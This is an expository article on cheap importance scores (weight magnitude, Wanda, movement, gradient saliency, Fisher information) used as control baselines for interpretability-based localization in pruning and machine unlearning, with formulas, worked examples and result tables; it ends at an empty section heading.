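# Weight-magnitude, gradient-saliency and Fisher-information scores as baselines for interpretability-based localization

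## Importance scores, localization and the need for a control

A neural network computes its outputs using many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, whose values are learned in training. An importance score assigns a number to each weight, or to each larger component, so that an engineer can rank them and treat the highest-ranked ones differently. The oldest scores take little computation. They include the size of the weight itself and how strongly the network's error responds to a small change in it. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, also pick out weights and components, but they usually make the stronger claim that these parts hold a particular fact or carry out a particular computation. Localization means identifying the parts responsible for a given fact, skill or behaviour. The simpler scores provide a baseline for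 localization because a researcher can use them to select the same number of weights as the interpretability method, treat those weights in the same way, and see whether the interpretability method does any better.

Suppose a team wants a language model to forget a few hundred facts about certain people. An interpretability method selects 10% of the model's weights as the place where the facts are stored. The team trains only those weights to suppress the facts, and the model stops giving the answers but still performs well on everything else. This result alone doesn't show that the method found where the facts were stored. If the model forgets just as well when the team trains a random 10% instead, the choice of weights didn't matter, and training a tenth of the model was enough. Suppose instead that the random 10% does worse, but the 10% with the largest gradients, a score that takes little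 compute, does as well as the interpretability method's selection. Then the choice of weights matters, but the team could have made an equally good choice without any account of how the model works, so the success is only weak evidence for the interpretability method's account.

Several groups have run this kind of comparison. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ranked parts of two open language models with three published localization methods, trained the top 10% to forget facts about fictitious authors, and did the same with a random 10%. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), which is about making models that handle both images and text forget particular people, raises almost the same question: "would any restriction of equal size do?" Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) study this question in image classifiers in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency,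 Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*.

### Weights, gradients and masks

A network consists of layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021) describes training as a repeated cycle. A forward pass runs an example through the layers, and a loss function measures how far the output is from the desired one. A backward pass then works from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with a small change in each weight. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient-based scores take little compute because one backward pass gives the gradient for every weight.

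Most current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of block. Attention blocks carry information between positions in the text. MLP blocks (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers call them feed-forward layers) transform the vector at each position separately. Leaving out some constant terms, an MLP block computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(xW_K)\,W_V = \sum_i c_i v_i$$

where $x$ is the incoming vector, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are matrices of weights, and $f$ is a nonlinear function. The first multiplication produces the coefficients $c_i$. The second adds up the rows $v_i$ of $W_V$, each multiplied by its coefficient, and these rows are the block's value vectors. A block typically has four times as many of them as $x$ has entries, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

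*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out that the sum above has almost the same form as a memory that looks up values by matching keys. The paper conjectured that each key responds to some pattern in the text, and that the matching value vector represents the words likely to follow that pattern. If so, a person's birthplace might be stored in a limited number of value vectors, and it makes sense to look for it there. Other teams select single weights or entire layers, but for this reason Lee and colleagues select whole value vectors. Following earlier work, they assume that knowledge sits mainly in the MLP blocks, and they leave attention out of the analysis.

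A mask records a selection. It is a list of zeros and ones, one for each parameter, with a one for every parameter selected. Its budget is the number or share of parameters that it may select. Training under a mask $m$ changes the parameters $\theta$ at each step by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\bigl(m \odot \nabla L(\theta_t)\bigr)$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss, $\eta$ the step size, and $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry. A zero in the mask freezes a weight without removing it, so the frozen 90% still take part in every computation. Habbati and colleagues stress that the mask leaves the loss as it was and only determines which weights can move. An experimenter can therefore swap one mask for another, hold everything else fixed, and put any difference in outcome down to the selection. The simplest substitute is a random control, a randomly drawn mask with the same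 budget as the mask under test.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge and keeps the rest. The developers describe the task with two collections of data: a forget set, whose influence they want to remove, and a retain set, on which performance must hold up. Retraining from scratch without the forget set is the standard against which researchers judge other methods, but it costs far too much for large models. Most methods instead adjust the existing model by solving a problem that Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write as

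$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\ell_f] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\ell_r]$$

The two terms are average losses over the forget set and the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the second one counts. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is usually the ordinary prediction loss. Methods differ mostly in the forget loss $\ell_f$, and four objectives recur:

- Gradient difference raises the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set (gradient ascent) while lowering it on the retain set.
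- NPO, from *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), pushes the probability of each forget-set answer below its value in the original model.
- SimNPO, which Fan and colleagues proposed, drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer.
- Random relabelling trains the model on the forget set with randomly drawn wrong labels.

The gradient ascent loss has no lower bound, so training can keep making the forget-set answers less likely and may badly damage the model's other abilities. The NPO and SimNPO losses cannot fall below zero, and their gradients on an example generally shrink as its answer becomes improbable.

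*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) gives four criteria for successful unlearning. Answers to forget-set prompts should change substantially, answers to paraphrases of those prompts should also change substantially, answers on the retain set should stay similar, and the procedure should use fewer resources than retraining. Because these criteria cover only outputs and resource use, a model can meet all of them and still hold the facts in a form that an attacker or further training can bring back. Meeting them therefore does not show that the facts are gone.

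### Ablation and activation patching

Interpretability researchers often choose components by experimenting on the running model. In an ablation they disable a component, for instance by replacing its output with zeros, and measure how much the behaviour suffers. In activation patching they replace the output with one from a different run. (An activation is a value that the network computes on the way from input to output.) *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) sets out the procedure as three runs, which a question about capitals can illustrate:

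1. In the clean run the model reads "The capital of France is", and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run the model reads "The capital of Italy is", so that it no longer has grounds to answer "Paris".
3. In the patched run the model reads the sentence about Italy again, but the researcher overwrites one chosen activation with its stored value from the clean run.

The researcher then needs a measure $M$ of the behaviour, such as the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs puts the effect on a convenient scale:

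$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Causal tracing, a well-known method of looking for where a model stores a fact, is a version of this procedure.

*reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing models that score other models' answers, distinguishes between the two directions of the swap. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the intact component is necessary for it. Zero ablation requires no contrasting pair of inputs, but it can push the network into states it never reaches in normal use.

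Patching results also have limits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a clean activation may not fit the corrupted context, that several redundant mechanisms may produce the same behaviour, and that the behaviour may depend on many activations jointly. It recommends adding ablations and control interventions that patch unrelated states. These controls serve the same purpose as a random mask, since an effect at the chosen site is stronger evidence for localization if other sites lack it.

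Activation patching shows where a signal takes effect while the model runs, but not which weights produced it. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that the places it finds include sites that only route or combine signals. The weights that produced the signal may lie in earlier layers. A team that patches activations to find a component, then trains that component's weights to remove a fact, is assuming that those weights store the fact, which the patching experiment does not test.

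### Three uses of a ranking

Engineers first ranked the parts of neural networks to decide which to delete, a practice called pruning. At the end of the 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. They wanted smaller networks that learned well, and they also hoped to understand a network through the few units that mattered. Measuring relevance directly takes a full pass through the training data for every unit, so they estimated it from a derivative. Soon afterwards, Le Cun, Denker and Solla's *Optimal Brain Damage* applied a similar idea to single weights, defining a weight's saliency as the change in the loss when the weight is deleted, meaning set to zero and frozen there. Their network had only about 2,600 parameters, but they judged deleting each one in turn too laborious and estimated saliency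 from second derivatives instead. They considered deleting the smallest weights a reasonable first strategy to improve on, and they also ran random deletions for comparison, so the random control is about as old as the scores.

Early work on pruning had several aims. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) lists better generalization, simpler networks, lower hardware requirements, faster further training and, in some cases, the extraction of rules. When interest in pruning and neural networks revived after 2012, the main motive became making large models more efficient to run. Hoefler and colleagues leave open whether removing weights makes networks of modern size much easier to interpret. Four scores from this tradition that take little compute recur in comparisons with localization methods. The magnitude score is the absolute value of a weight, and gradient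 saliency uses the gradient of a loss at that weight. The Fisher score is usually an average of squared gradients, and the movement score depends on whether fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) moves the weight away from zero or towards it.

A ranking can also determine which weights to train. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies to weights the idea behind saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. It ranks weights by the size of the gradient of the loss on the forget set, then trains only the top-ranked weights to make the model forget that set, without deleting any weights.

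When the purpose is explanation, the ranking should pick out the parts the model uses to carry out a task. Researchers call such a set of components and connections a circuit, and they use ablations and patching as evidence that they have found one.

A score designed for deleting weights may not suit training or explanation. Suppose the training loss for a single weight $w$ is $(w-2)^2$, and training has brought $w$ to 2. Deleting the weight raises the loss from 0 to 4, so a pruner should keep it. But the gradient of that loss is zero at $w = 2$, so a score based on it would rank the weight last. Le Cun and colleagues left the gradient out of their estimate because it vanishes once training has converged. A weight whose value is already 0 can be deleted with no effect, but it may still be a good one to train for unlearning, because the unlearning loss differs from the original training loss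 and may have a large gradient at that weight.

The effect of deleting a unit can also be a poor measure of how much the unit explains. Mozer and Smolensky observed that a unit with large outgoing weights may have nearly the same activity on every input, in which case a constant could replace it. Deleting the unit without replacing it might do real damage, because later layers rely on the constant. Yet the unit carries almost no information about which input the network has received, and patching its activation from one run into another would have almost no effect. A ranking may also describe a computation correctly and still be a poor guide to which weights a team should train.

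Scores that take little compute came back into use as controls because unlearning methods began to combine a way of choosing weights with a way of training them. Habbati and colleagues point out that earlier studies mostly compared SalUn as a whole with other complete methods, so it was unclear whether the mask or the training objective produced the forgetting. Replacing only the mask separates their effects, and these scores are convenient replacements because they can rank the same weights under the same budget without a theory of what those weights do.

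Boglioni and colleagues call it circular to check one localization method against another, because overlap between two selections measures only how far the methods agree, and they may both be wrong. Researchers can instead compare the effects of intervening on each selection. They can also train a fact into a region they chose beforehand, so that they know the correct location before they apply any method.

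## Weight magnitude and movement during training

Computing a weight's magnitude score, $|w|$, requires no data and no run of the model. Pruning keeps the weights marked by a mask and sets the others to zero. Among all masks that keep the same number of weights, the one that keeps those with the largest magnitudes minimizes the sum of the squares of the deleted weights. This mask therefore changes the weights as little as possible, but it doesn't necessarily minimize the change in the model's behaviour.

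Ranking weights by magnitude uses no data, so the ranking is the same for every fact and task. A magnitude mask meant to locate where a model stores the capital of France would select the same weights as one meant to locate how it adds numbers. Magnitude therefore measures, at best, how much a weight matters in general, which makes it a useful baseline for a mask meant to be specific to one fact.

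Magnitude can mislead even as a measure of general importance. In many networks, an engineer can shrink some weights and enlarge others without changing any output, as the next section explains. Small components can also be important. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) ranked attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) by the size of their weights and found that the smallest were disproportionately the heads that produce the output of a known circuit.

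### The choice of comparison group

Ranking weights also requires choosing which ones to compare with each other. A researcher can rank all the weights in the network together, or rank them within each layer and select the same fraction from each. A researcher can also rank more finely, within each row or column of a weight matrix $W$. Row $i$ contains the weights used to compute output $i$, and column $j$ contains the weights that multiply input $j$.

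In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) deleted the smallest half of the weights in LLaMA-7B, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters, and varied only the group within which weights were ranked. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss per token, where lower is better. Perplexity rose from 5.68 in the unpruned model to 17.29 when they ranked weights within each layer, 13.41 within each row and 8.86 within each column. In image classifiers, ranking by row had no similar advantage over ranking by layer.

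Ranking over the whole network has a different problem, because some weight matrices have larger entries than others throughout. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) pruned the small language model OPT-125M this way. A single magnitude threshold deleted almost all of the value and output matrices in an attention block but left the query and key matrices fairly dense. With 90% of the weights removed and the rest retrained during pruning, perplexity was 54.79, compared with 47.62 when weights were ranked by magnitude within layers. Researchers who use magnitude as a baseline should therefore try ranking weights within more than one comparison group. Otherwise, an interpretability method may outperform it only because the baseline was badly set up.

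Magnitude can also help construct a random control. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) deleted 1,000 targeted weights from a model and tested whether deleting any similar 1,000 would have the same effect. For each weight matrix, the experimenters sorted the weights into ten bands by absolute value, then drew as many untargeted weights from each band as the targeted set had in that band. The two sets had nearly the same distribution of magnitudes, so any difference in effect had to come from something other than magnitude.

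### Wanda: magnitude times input size

Sun and colleagues proposed a score called Wanda (for "weights and activations"), which multiplies the magnitude of a weight by the size of the input it reads:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot \lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

Here $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ over all the tokens in a sample of text, and $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Computing this norm requires one forward pass and no gradients.

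The formula follows from asking how much the layer's output changes when one weight is deleted. On token $t$, deleting $W_{ij}$ changes output $i$ by $W_{ij}X_{tj}$. Squaring this and adding over tokens gives

$$\sum_t (W_{ij}X_{tj})^2 = W_{ij}^2\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2^2 = S_{ij}^2$$

The Wanda score thus equals the size of the error that deleting this one weight would cause in its layer's output. Sun and colleagues compare it to Optimal Brain Damage applied to each neuron separately, with the neuron's output in place of the training loss.

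Magnitude ranks weights correctly when their inputs are all about the same size, but in large language models input sizes vary widely. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, in models above roughly 6 billion parameters, a few activations are about 100 times larger than the rest, and that zeroing them makes the model's predictions much worse. A small weight applied to one of these activations can contribute more to the output than a large weight applied to an ordinary one.

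Wanda multiplies the magnitudes of all the weights in a column by the same number, because those weights read the same input. Within a column it therefore ranks weights exactly as magnitude does, and both methods produce the perplexity of 8.86 reported above when weights are ranked this way. New data can only change how weights in different columns rank against each other. When Sun and colleagues ranked weights within layers, multiplying by input size lowered LLaMA-7B's perplexity from 17.29 to 7.95. Ranking within rows, their preferred setting, lowered it further to 7.26. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compares magnitude ranked over the whole network with Wanda ranked within rows, so a difference between its two conditions could come from the data, the grouping or both.

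Wanda's advantage over magnitude pruning grows as engineers delete more weights. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) reports that deleting 50% of Llama 2 7B's weights gave a perplexity of 14.90 with magnitude pruning and 6.31 with Wanda. At 60%, the figures were about 3,700 and 9.21. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) reports a similar gap for a newer, smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, where deleting half the weights gave a perplexity of 54.04 with magnitude pruning and 13.44 with Wanda.

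How specific Wanda scores are to a task depends on the text used to compute them. Sun and colleagues used 128 passages of general web text, and a single passage worked almost as well, with a perplexity of 7.66. This suggests that the inputs' sizes are mostly a stable property of the model, and that Wanda computed on general text still measures general importance. *ConceptPrune* (2024) used this pruning score for localization, computing it on prompts for an image-generating model to find weights whose deletion would stop the model from producing a chosen concept. A weight can score highly on these prompts because it matters for all prompts, so researchers also need its score on unrelated prompts to show that it is specific to the concept.

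Wanda also leaves out everything that happens after the layer, where a small error in one output may affect the model's answer more than a large error in another. *F-WANDA* (2026) tried to correct for this by reweighting the score with Fisher information, which requires a backward pass. In single runs with half the weights deleted, the reweighting raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by a modest 1.6 percentage points on Llama 2 7B and 1.4 on the 13B model.

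### Comparisons with random masks

If magnitude and Wanda scores carry information about importance, masks chosen with them should outperform random masks when every weight outside the mask is deleted. *MASKerade* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that answer questions about images, built on Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma3-1B. The pretrained MLP weights stayed frozen, and each mask kept two weights in every group of four neighbouring weights and set the other two to zero. The random masks therefore kept as many weights in each layer as the others.

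| Benchmark | Model | Random | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (questions about scenes) | Qwen3-1.7B | 43.4 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| GQA | Gemma3-1B | 36.5 | 46.1 | 47.5 |
| TextVQA (reading text in images) | Qwen3-1.7B | 28.2 | 43.2 | 44.0 |
| TextVQA | Gemma3-1B | 13.5 | 28.9 | 30.3 |

Magnitude and Wanda both beat random masks on all five benchmarks and with both models. Their results were much closer to each other than to those of random masks, and Wanda did not always beat magnitude. Unlike in ordinary pruning, each masked layer had four masks, with a small additional network choosing two of them for each token, and only every second MLP block was masked.

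Zhang and colleagues also trained masks directly on the task, which scored higher still, at 62.0 on GQA with the Qwen model. They usually set the starting scores for this training to the weights' magnitudes plus noise. When they shuffled these scores among the weights as a control, accuracy on a science question benchmark fell from 64.0 to 55.2 with the two-in-four masks. The starting scores therefore helped by identifying which weights were large, and training the mask did not fully make up for losing that information.

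These benchmarks test broad abilities, where a score for general importance ought to do well. They also delete the unselected weights, whereas most unlearning experiments freeze them. This matters because an advantage under deletion can vanish once training begins. Jang and colleagues deleted 70% of Llama 2 7B's weights in one step and got a perplexity of about 44,000 with magnitude and 70 with Wanda. After they retrained the surviving weights with the masks fixed, perplexity was 7.72 with magnitude and 8.06 with Wanda. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) found that differences between pruning scores also shrank, and nearly disappeared in larger models, after a step that adjusts the surviving weights to compensate for the deletions. The differences can persist at extreme budgets. When Jang and colleagues kept only 5% of the 13B model's weights, perplexity after retraining was 45.48 with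 magnitude and 19.14 with Wanda.

### Movement

Retraining also produces information that a ranking can use. In *Movement Pruning*, Sanh, Wolf and Rush (2020) worked with BERT, a language model that engineers at the time typically fine-tuned separately for each task. They pointed out that fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their pretrained values. The smallest weights mostly stay the smallest, so pretraining largely determines a magnitude ranking, and they wanted a score that would depend on the task.

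Their method gives each weight $W_{ij}$ a separate score $S_{ij}$. The mask entry $M_{ij}$ is 1 if the score is among the top $v$ percent and 0 otherwise, and the layer computes

$$a_i = \sum_j W_{ij}M_{ij}x_j$$

The aim is to train the scores along with the weights. By the chain rule, the loss changes with a mask entry at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial M_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}\,W_{ij}\,x_j$$

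A small change in a score normally leaves the mask as it was, so the true gradient with respect to the score is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for training. Sanh and colleagues get around this with the straight-through estimator, an approximation that uses the gradient for the mask entry as if it were the gradient for the score. For a weight that is in the mask, $\partial L/\partial W_{ij}$ equals $(\partial L/\partial a_i)\,x_j$. Substituting this gives

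$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial S_{ij}} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\,W_{ij}$$

If the score starts at zero and moves against this gradient with step size $\alpha_S$, then after $T$ steps it is

$$S_{ij}^{(T)} = -\alpha_S\sum_{t<T}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right)^{(t)}W_{ij}^{(t)}$$

The movement score is minus the sum, over training steps, of gradient times weight. Training moves a weight in the direction opposite to its gradient. When the weight and the gradient have opposite signs, training therefore pushes the weight away from zero, and the score rises because their product is negative. When they have the same sign, training pushes the weight towards zero and the score falls. The expression for $\partial L/\partial M_{ij}$ does not contain the mask entry, so scores continue to change for weights outside the mask, and those weights can re-enter it.

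A short calculation makes the contrast with magnitude clearer. Suppose a weight stays in the mask and moves by plain gradient descent with a small, constant step size $\eta$. Then each change $w_{t+1}-w_t$ equals $-\eta$ times the gradient, and

$$-\sum_{t<T} g_t w_t = \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_{t<T} w_t\,(w_{t+1}-w_t) \approx \frac{w_T^2-w_0^2}{2\eta}$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$. The score is roughly proportional to the growth in the weight's square. Magnitude depends only on where the weight ends up, so it favours weights that are far from zero. Movement depends on the difference between the end and the start, so it favours weights that training has pushed away from zero, even if they are still small. A weight that shrinks from 2.0 to 1.9 has a high magnitude score and a negative movement score.

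Sanh and colleagues compared magnitude and movement pruning on BERT-base, whose transformer layers have about 84 million parameters. On each task, all the methods fine-tuned the model for the same number of steps and removed weights gradually. On SQuAD, where the model finds the answer to a question in a passage, the full fine-tuned model had an F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, of 88.1. With 10% of the weights left, magnitude scored 78.5 and movement 81.7. With 3% left, magnitude scored 54.5 and movement 76.3, while a movement variant that sets a threshold for the score instead of fixing the number of weights reached 79.9. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy with 3% of the weights was 68.9% for magnitude and 76.1% for movement, compared with 84.5% for the full model.

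When more than 70% of the weights remained, however, magnitude pruning lost little or no performance and beat movement pruning. General importance seems to be enough when most of the network is kept, but information about the task becomes valuable when only a small part is. Movement is therefore a natural baseline for localization, which usually concerns small parts of a network. The choice of comparison group mattered less here than in the experiments on larger models. Ranking weights across the whole network and within each matrix gave similar results, except that with 3% of the weights left, network-wide ranking was 2.3 F1 points better for movement.

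The sign of the product is essential. Sanh and colleagues proved that, for small steps and a smooth loss, replacing a weight in the mask with one whose score has overtaken it lowers the training loss. The guarantee fails if weights are ranked by the absolute value of the score, because a weight that training is driving towards zero would then rank as high as one that it is strengthening. The gradient scores in the next section mostly discard the sign, and they take the gradient at a single point instead of summing over a training run.

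Movement measures which weights a particular round of fine-tuning strengthened, so it is specific to a task but requires a training run on that task. If a model learned a fact in pretraining, fine-tuning it on that fact may strengthen different weights from the ones that already store it.

### Weight change and skill grafting

The weight-change score is a simpler way to use a training run. It is $|\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pre}}|$, the absolute difference between a weight's fine-tuned and pretrained values. Some papers also call this "movement", but it differs from the movement score. Changes from 0.4 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.4 give the same weight-change score but movement scores with opposite signs. A weight that crosses from −0.2 to 0.2 has a large weight change but a movement score near zero.

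It seems natural to expect the most-changed weights to be where a model keeps a newly learned skill. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested this by grafting. They took a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version and built a third model

$$\bar\theta(m) = m\odot\theta_{\text{ft}} + (1-m)\odot\theta_{\text{pre}}$$

which has the fine-tuned values inside the mask $m$ and the pretrained values everywhere else. If the grafted model performs the task about as well as the fine-tuned one, the changes inside the mask are sufficient for the skill. No further training takes place, so the other weights cannot adapt to the selection.

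The most-changed weights did poorly when only a few weights were selected, so Panigrahi and colleagues used them only as a starting point for learning a better mask. They gave every weight a continuous mask value between 0 and 1, then adjusted these values over 100 gradient steps to lower the grafted model's task loss, which added some weights to the initial set and removed others. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on a range of language tasks. With up to 4,096 training examples per class, a mask of at most 0.01% of the parameters, fewer than 8,500 weights, recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance on every task.

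They also grafted random masks and masks with the highest Fisher scores in the pretrained model. At a budget of 0.01%, the results on four tasks were as follows (accuracy in percent, except F1 for QQP):

| Task | Full fine-tuning | Learned mask | Fisher mask | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.3 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 |
| AG News (topic) | 92.7 | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 |
| QNLI (does the text answer the question?) | 88.0 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 |
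| QQP (duplicate questions) | 79.6 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 |

The learned mask beat both controls, by a wide margin on three of the tasks. It had an advantage, though, because the procedure chose it by directly lowering the loss on the task. The result shows that a very small set of changes is enough for the skill and that the most-changed weights are a poor guide to it, but not that the skill has only one location. On SST-2 with a budget of 0.1%, two almost separate sets of changes were each nearly sufficient. The learned mask reached 92.5% and the Fisher mask 91.5%, though only about 4% of the weights in the two masks combined were in both.

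There is better evidence that the masks are specific to their tasks. Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one model on eight datasets at once and learned a mask for each. The masks overlapped little, and grafting the weights in one mask mainly improved its own task and a few similar ones. A magnitude mask would be identical for all eight tasks, so it could not show this pattern.

The skill also depends on the pretrained weights outside the mask. When the researchers set those weights to zero instead of returning them to their pretrained values, even masks that kept 90% of the parameters failed without retraining. A graft locates what fine-tuning added to a model that already had most of the necessary abilities, so the task uses more of the network than the 0.01% in the graft.

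The finding also depended on the training algorithm. Panigrahi and colleagues ran their main experiments with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. When they fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a common alternative, they found no small mask that worked well. Small masks worked again after they added a penalty proportional to $\lVert\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pre}}\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute weight changes, to the fine-tuning loss. A likely reason is that AdamW divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. Weights with very small gradients can then move about as far as weights with large ones, which spreads the change over many more parameters. When they trained on eight tasks at once, AdamW produced separate small masks without any penalty, and the researchers speculate that having to do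 well on several tasks encourages a model to keep the tasks separate. If no small mask works in a model trained with AdamW, the training method may therefore be the reason, even if a small set of changes would have been enough to learn the task.

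## Gradient saliency and Fisher information

Unlike the movement score, gradient saliency and the Fisher score require no training run. Both come from the same approximation of how much setting a weight to zero changes the loss.

### The expansion behind the scores

Let $L$ be the loss and $g_i$ its gradient at weight $w_i$. Let $H_{ij}$ be the second derivative of the loss with respect to $w_i$ and $w_j$. The table of all these second derivatives is the Hessian matrix. Deleting a set $S$ of weights moves each weight in it by $-w_i$, and a Taylor expansion to second order gives

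$$\Delta L_S \approx -\sum_{i\in S} w_i g_i \;+\; \tfrac12\sum_{i\in S} w_i^2 H_{ii} \;+\; \sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j\in S}} w_i w_j H_{ij}$$

The first term extends the current slope of the loss to the point where the weight is zero. The second corrects for the curvature along each weight. The cross terms appear only when several weights are deleted, because removing one can change how removing another affects the loss.

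Keeping the first term and dropping its sign gives the score $|w_i g_i|$. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, reached it by a slightly different route. They multiplied each weight by a switch $c_i$, which is 1 when the connection is present and 0 when it is absent. Trying every switch in a network with $m$ weights takes $m+1$ forward passes over the data. They instead let the switches take any value and computed the derivative at $c_i = 1$:

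$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_i}\right|_{c=1} = w_i g_i$$

One forward and one backward pass give this derivative for every weight at once. The method takes the absolute value because a connection with a large derivative in either direction has a considerable effect on the loss. It also divides each score by the sum of all the scores, which doesn't affect the ranking.

Some methods use the gradient's size, $|g_i|$, without multiplying by the weight, which measures how fast the loss changes when a weight moves by a small fixed amount. The product $|w_i g_i|$ measures how fast the loss changes when a weight shrinks by a small percentage, so it is the better guide to what happens if the weight is removed. For example, the loss is sensitive to a weight of 0.001 with a gradient of 5, but removing that weight moves it by only 0.001, which changes the loss by about 0.005.

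For choosing which weights to train, $|g|$ is the more natural score. One small step of gradient descent under a mask $m$, with step size $\eta$, changes the loss by about

$$-\eta\sum_{i\in m} g_i^2$$

so among masks with the same budget, the one with the largest gradients lowers the loss fastest at the first step. SalUn, which trains its selected weights, uses $|g|$, whereas SNIP deletes weights and uses $|w\cdot g|$. Papers call both "gradient saliency", so a comparison should specify which one it used.

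Le Cun and colleagues kept the second term instead. Optimal Brain Damage makes three simplifications. It ignores the cross terms, it assumes that training has converged so that the gradients are zero, and it ignores everything beyond second order. What remains is

$$s_i = \tfrac12 w_i^2 H_{ii}$$

The full Hessian of Le Cun and colleagues' small network had about 6.5 million entries, but this score needs only the diagonal. They computed it with a backward recursion that takes about as much computation as the gradient. The sum of the scores predicted the rise in the loss well until they had deleted about 30% of the weights, after which the cross terms and higher-order terms became too large to ignore. Deleting weights by this score raised the loss much less than deleting them by magnitude, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve did not fit on the same plot.

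Hassibi and Stork objected to ignoring the cross terms. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, scores a weight by $w_i^2/(2[H^{-1}]_{ii})$, where $H$ is the full Hessian. This estimates how much the loss rises when the weight is deleted and the remaining weights are adjusted to compensate as well as possible. Inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight is infeasible for a modern network, so most later scores keep only the diagonal.

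### A worked example

A model with three weights shows how far these scores can disagree. The prediction is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$ and the loss is half the squared error. The input is $(1, 10, 1)$, the weights are $(2, 0.3, -1)$ and the target is 3. The model predicts $2 + 3 - 1 = 4$, so the error is 1 and the loss is 0.5. Each weight's gradient is the error times its input, and its second derivative $H_{ii}$ is that input squared.

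| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 0.3 | −1 |
| Magnitude $\lvert w\rvert$ | 2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Gradient $g$ | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| SNIP $\lvert w\cdot g\rvert$ | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Squared gradient $g^2$ | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| First term $-w\cdot g$ | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Second term $\tfrac12w^2H$ | 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| True change in loss on deletion | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Deleting the largest weight, $w_1$, leaves the loss unchanged, because the prediction falls from 4 to 2 and misses the target by the same distance on the other side. Magnitude ranks this weight first. SNIP and the second-derivative score both rank it above $w_3$, although deleting $w_3$ raises the loss by 1.5. The second-derivative score makes this error because it omits the first-order term, which is not zero because the model has not converged. The squared gradient correctly ranks $w_2$ above $w_1$ but cannot separate $w_1$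 from $w_3$. Adding the first-order and second-order terms gives the exact change in loss, since this loss has no higher-order terms.

Deleting weights in pairs adds the cross terms to the change in loss. Removing $w_2$ or $w_3$ alone raises the loss by 1.5, but removing both leaves it unchanged, because one raised the prediction and the other lowered it. Removing $w_1$ and $w_3$ together lowers the loss by 0.5. A ranking that scores one weight at a time cannot account for such combinations, whichever score it uses.

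Now suppose the target is 4, which the model predicts exactly. The error is zero, so every gradient is zero. SNIP and the squared gradient therefore give each weight a score of zero, even though deleting the weights one at a time raises the loss by 2, 4.5 and 0.5. The second-derivative score matches all three increases. The magnitude and Wanda scores are unchanged. Wanda multiplies weight by input size and gives $(2, 3, 1)$, which ranks the weights correctly.

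Researchers usually try to localize facts that a model predicts reliably. When the model gives the correct answer a probability near 1, the gradient of the prediction loss is very small, and the ranking depends on the little error that remains. SNIP avoids this problem in its original use because Lee, Ajanthan and Torr pruned networks before training, when errors are large.

### Averaging over examples

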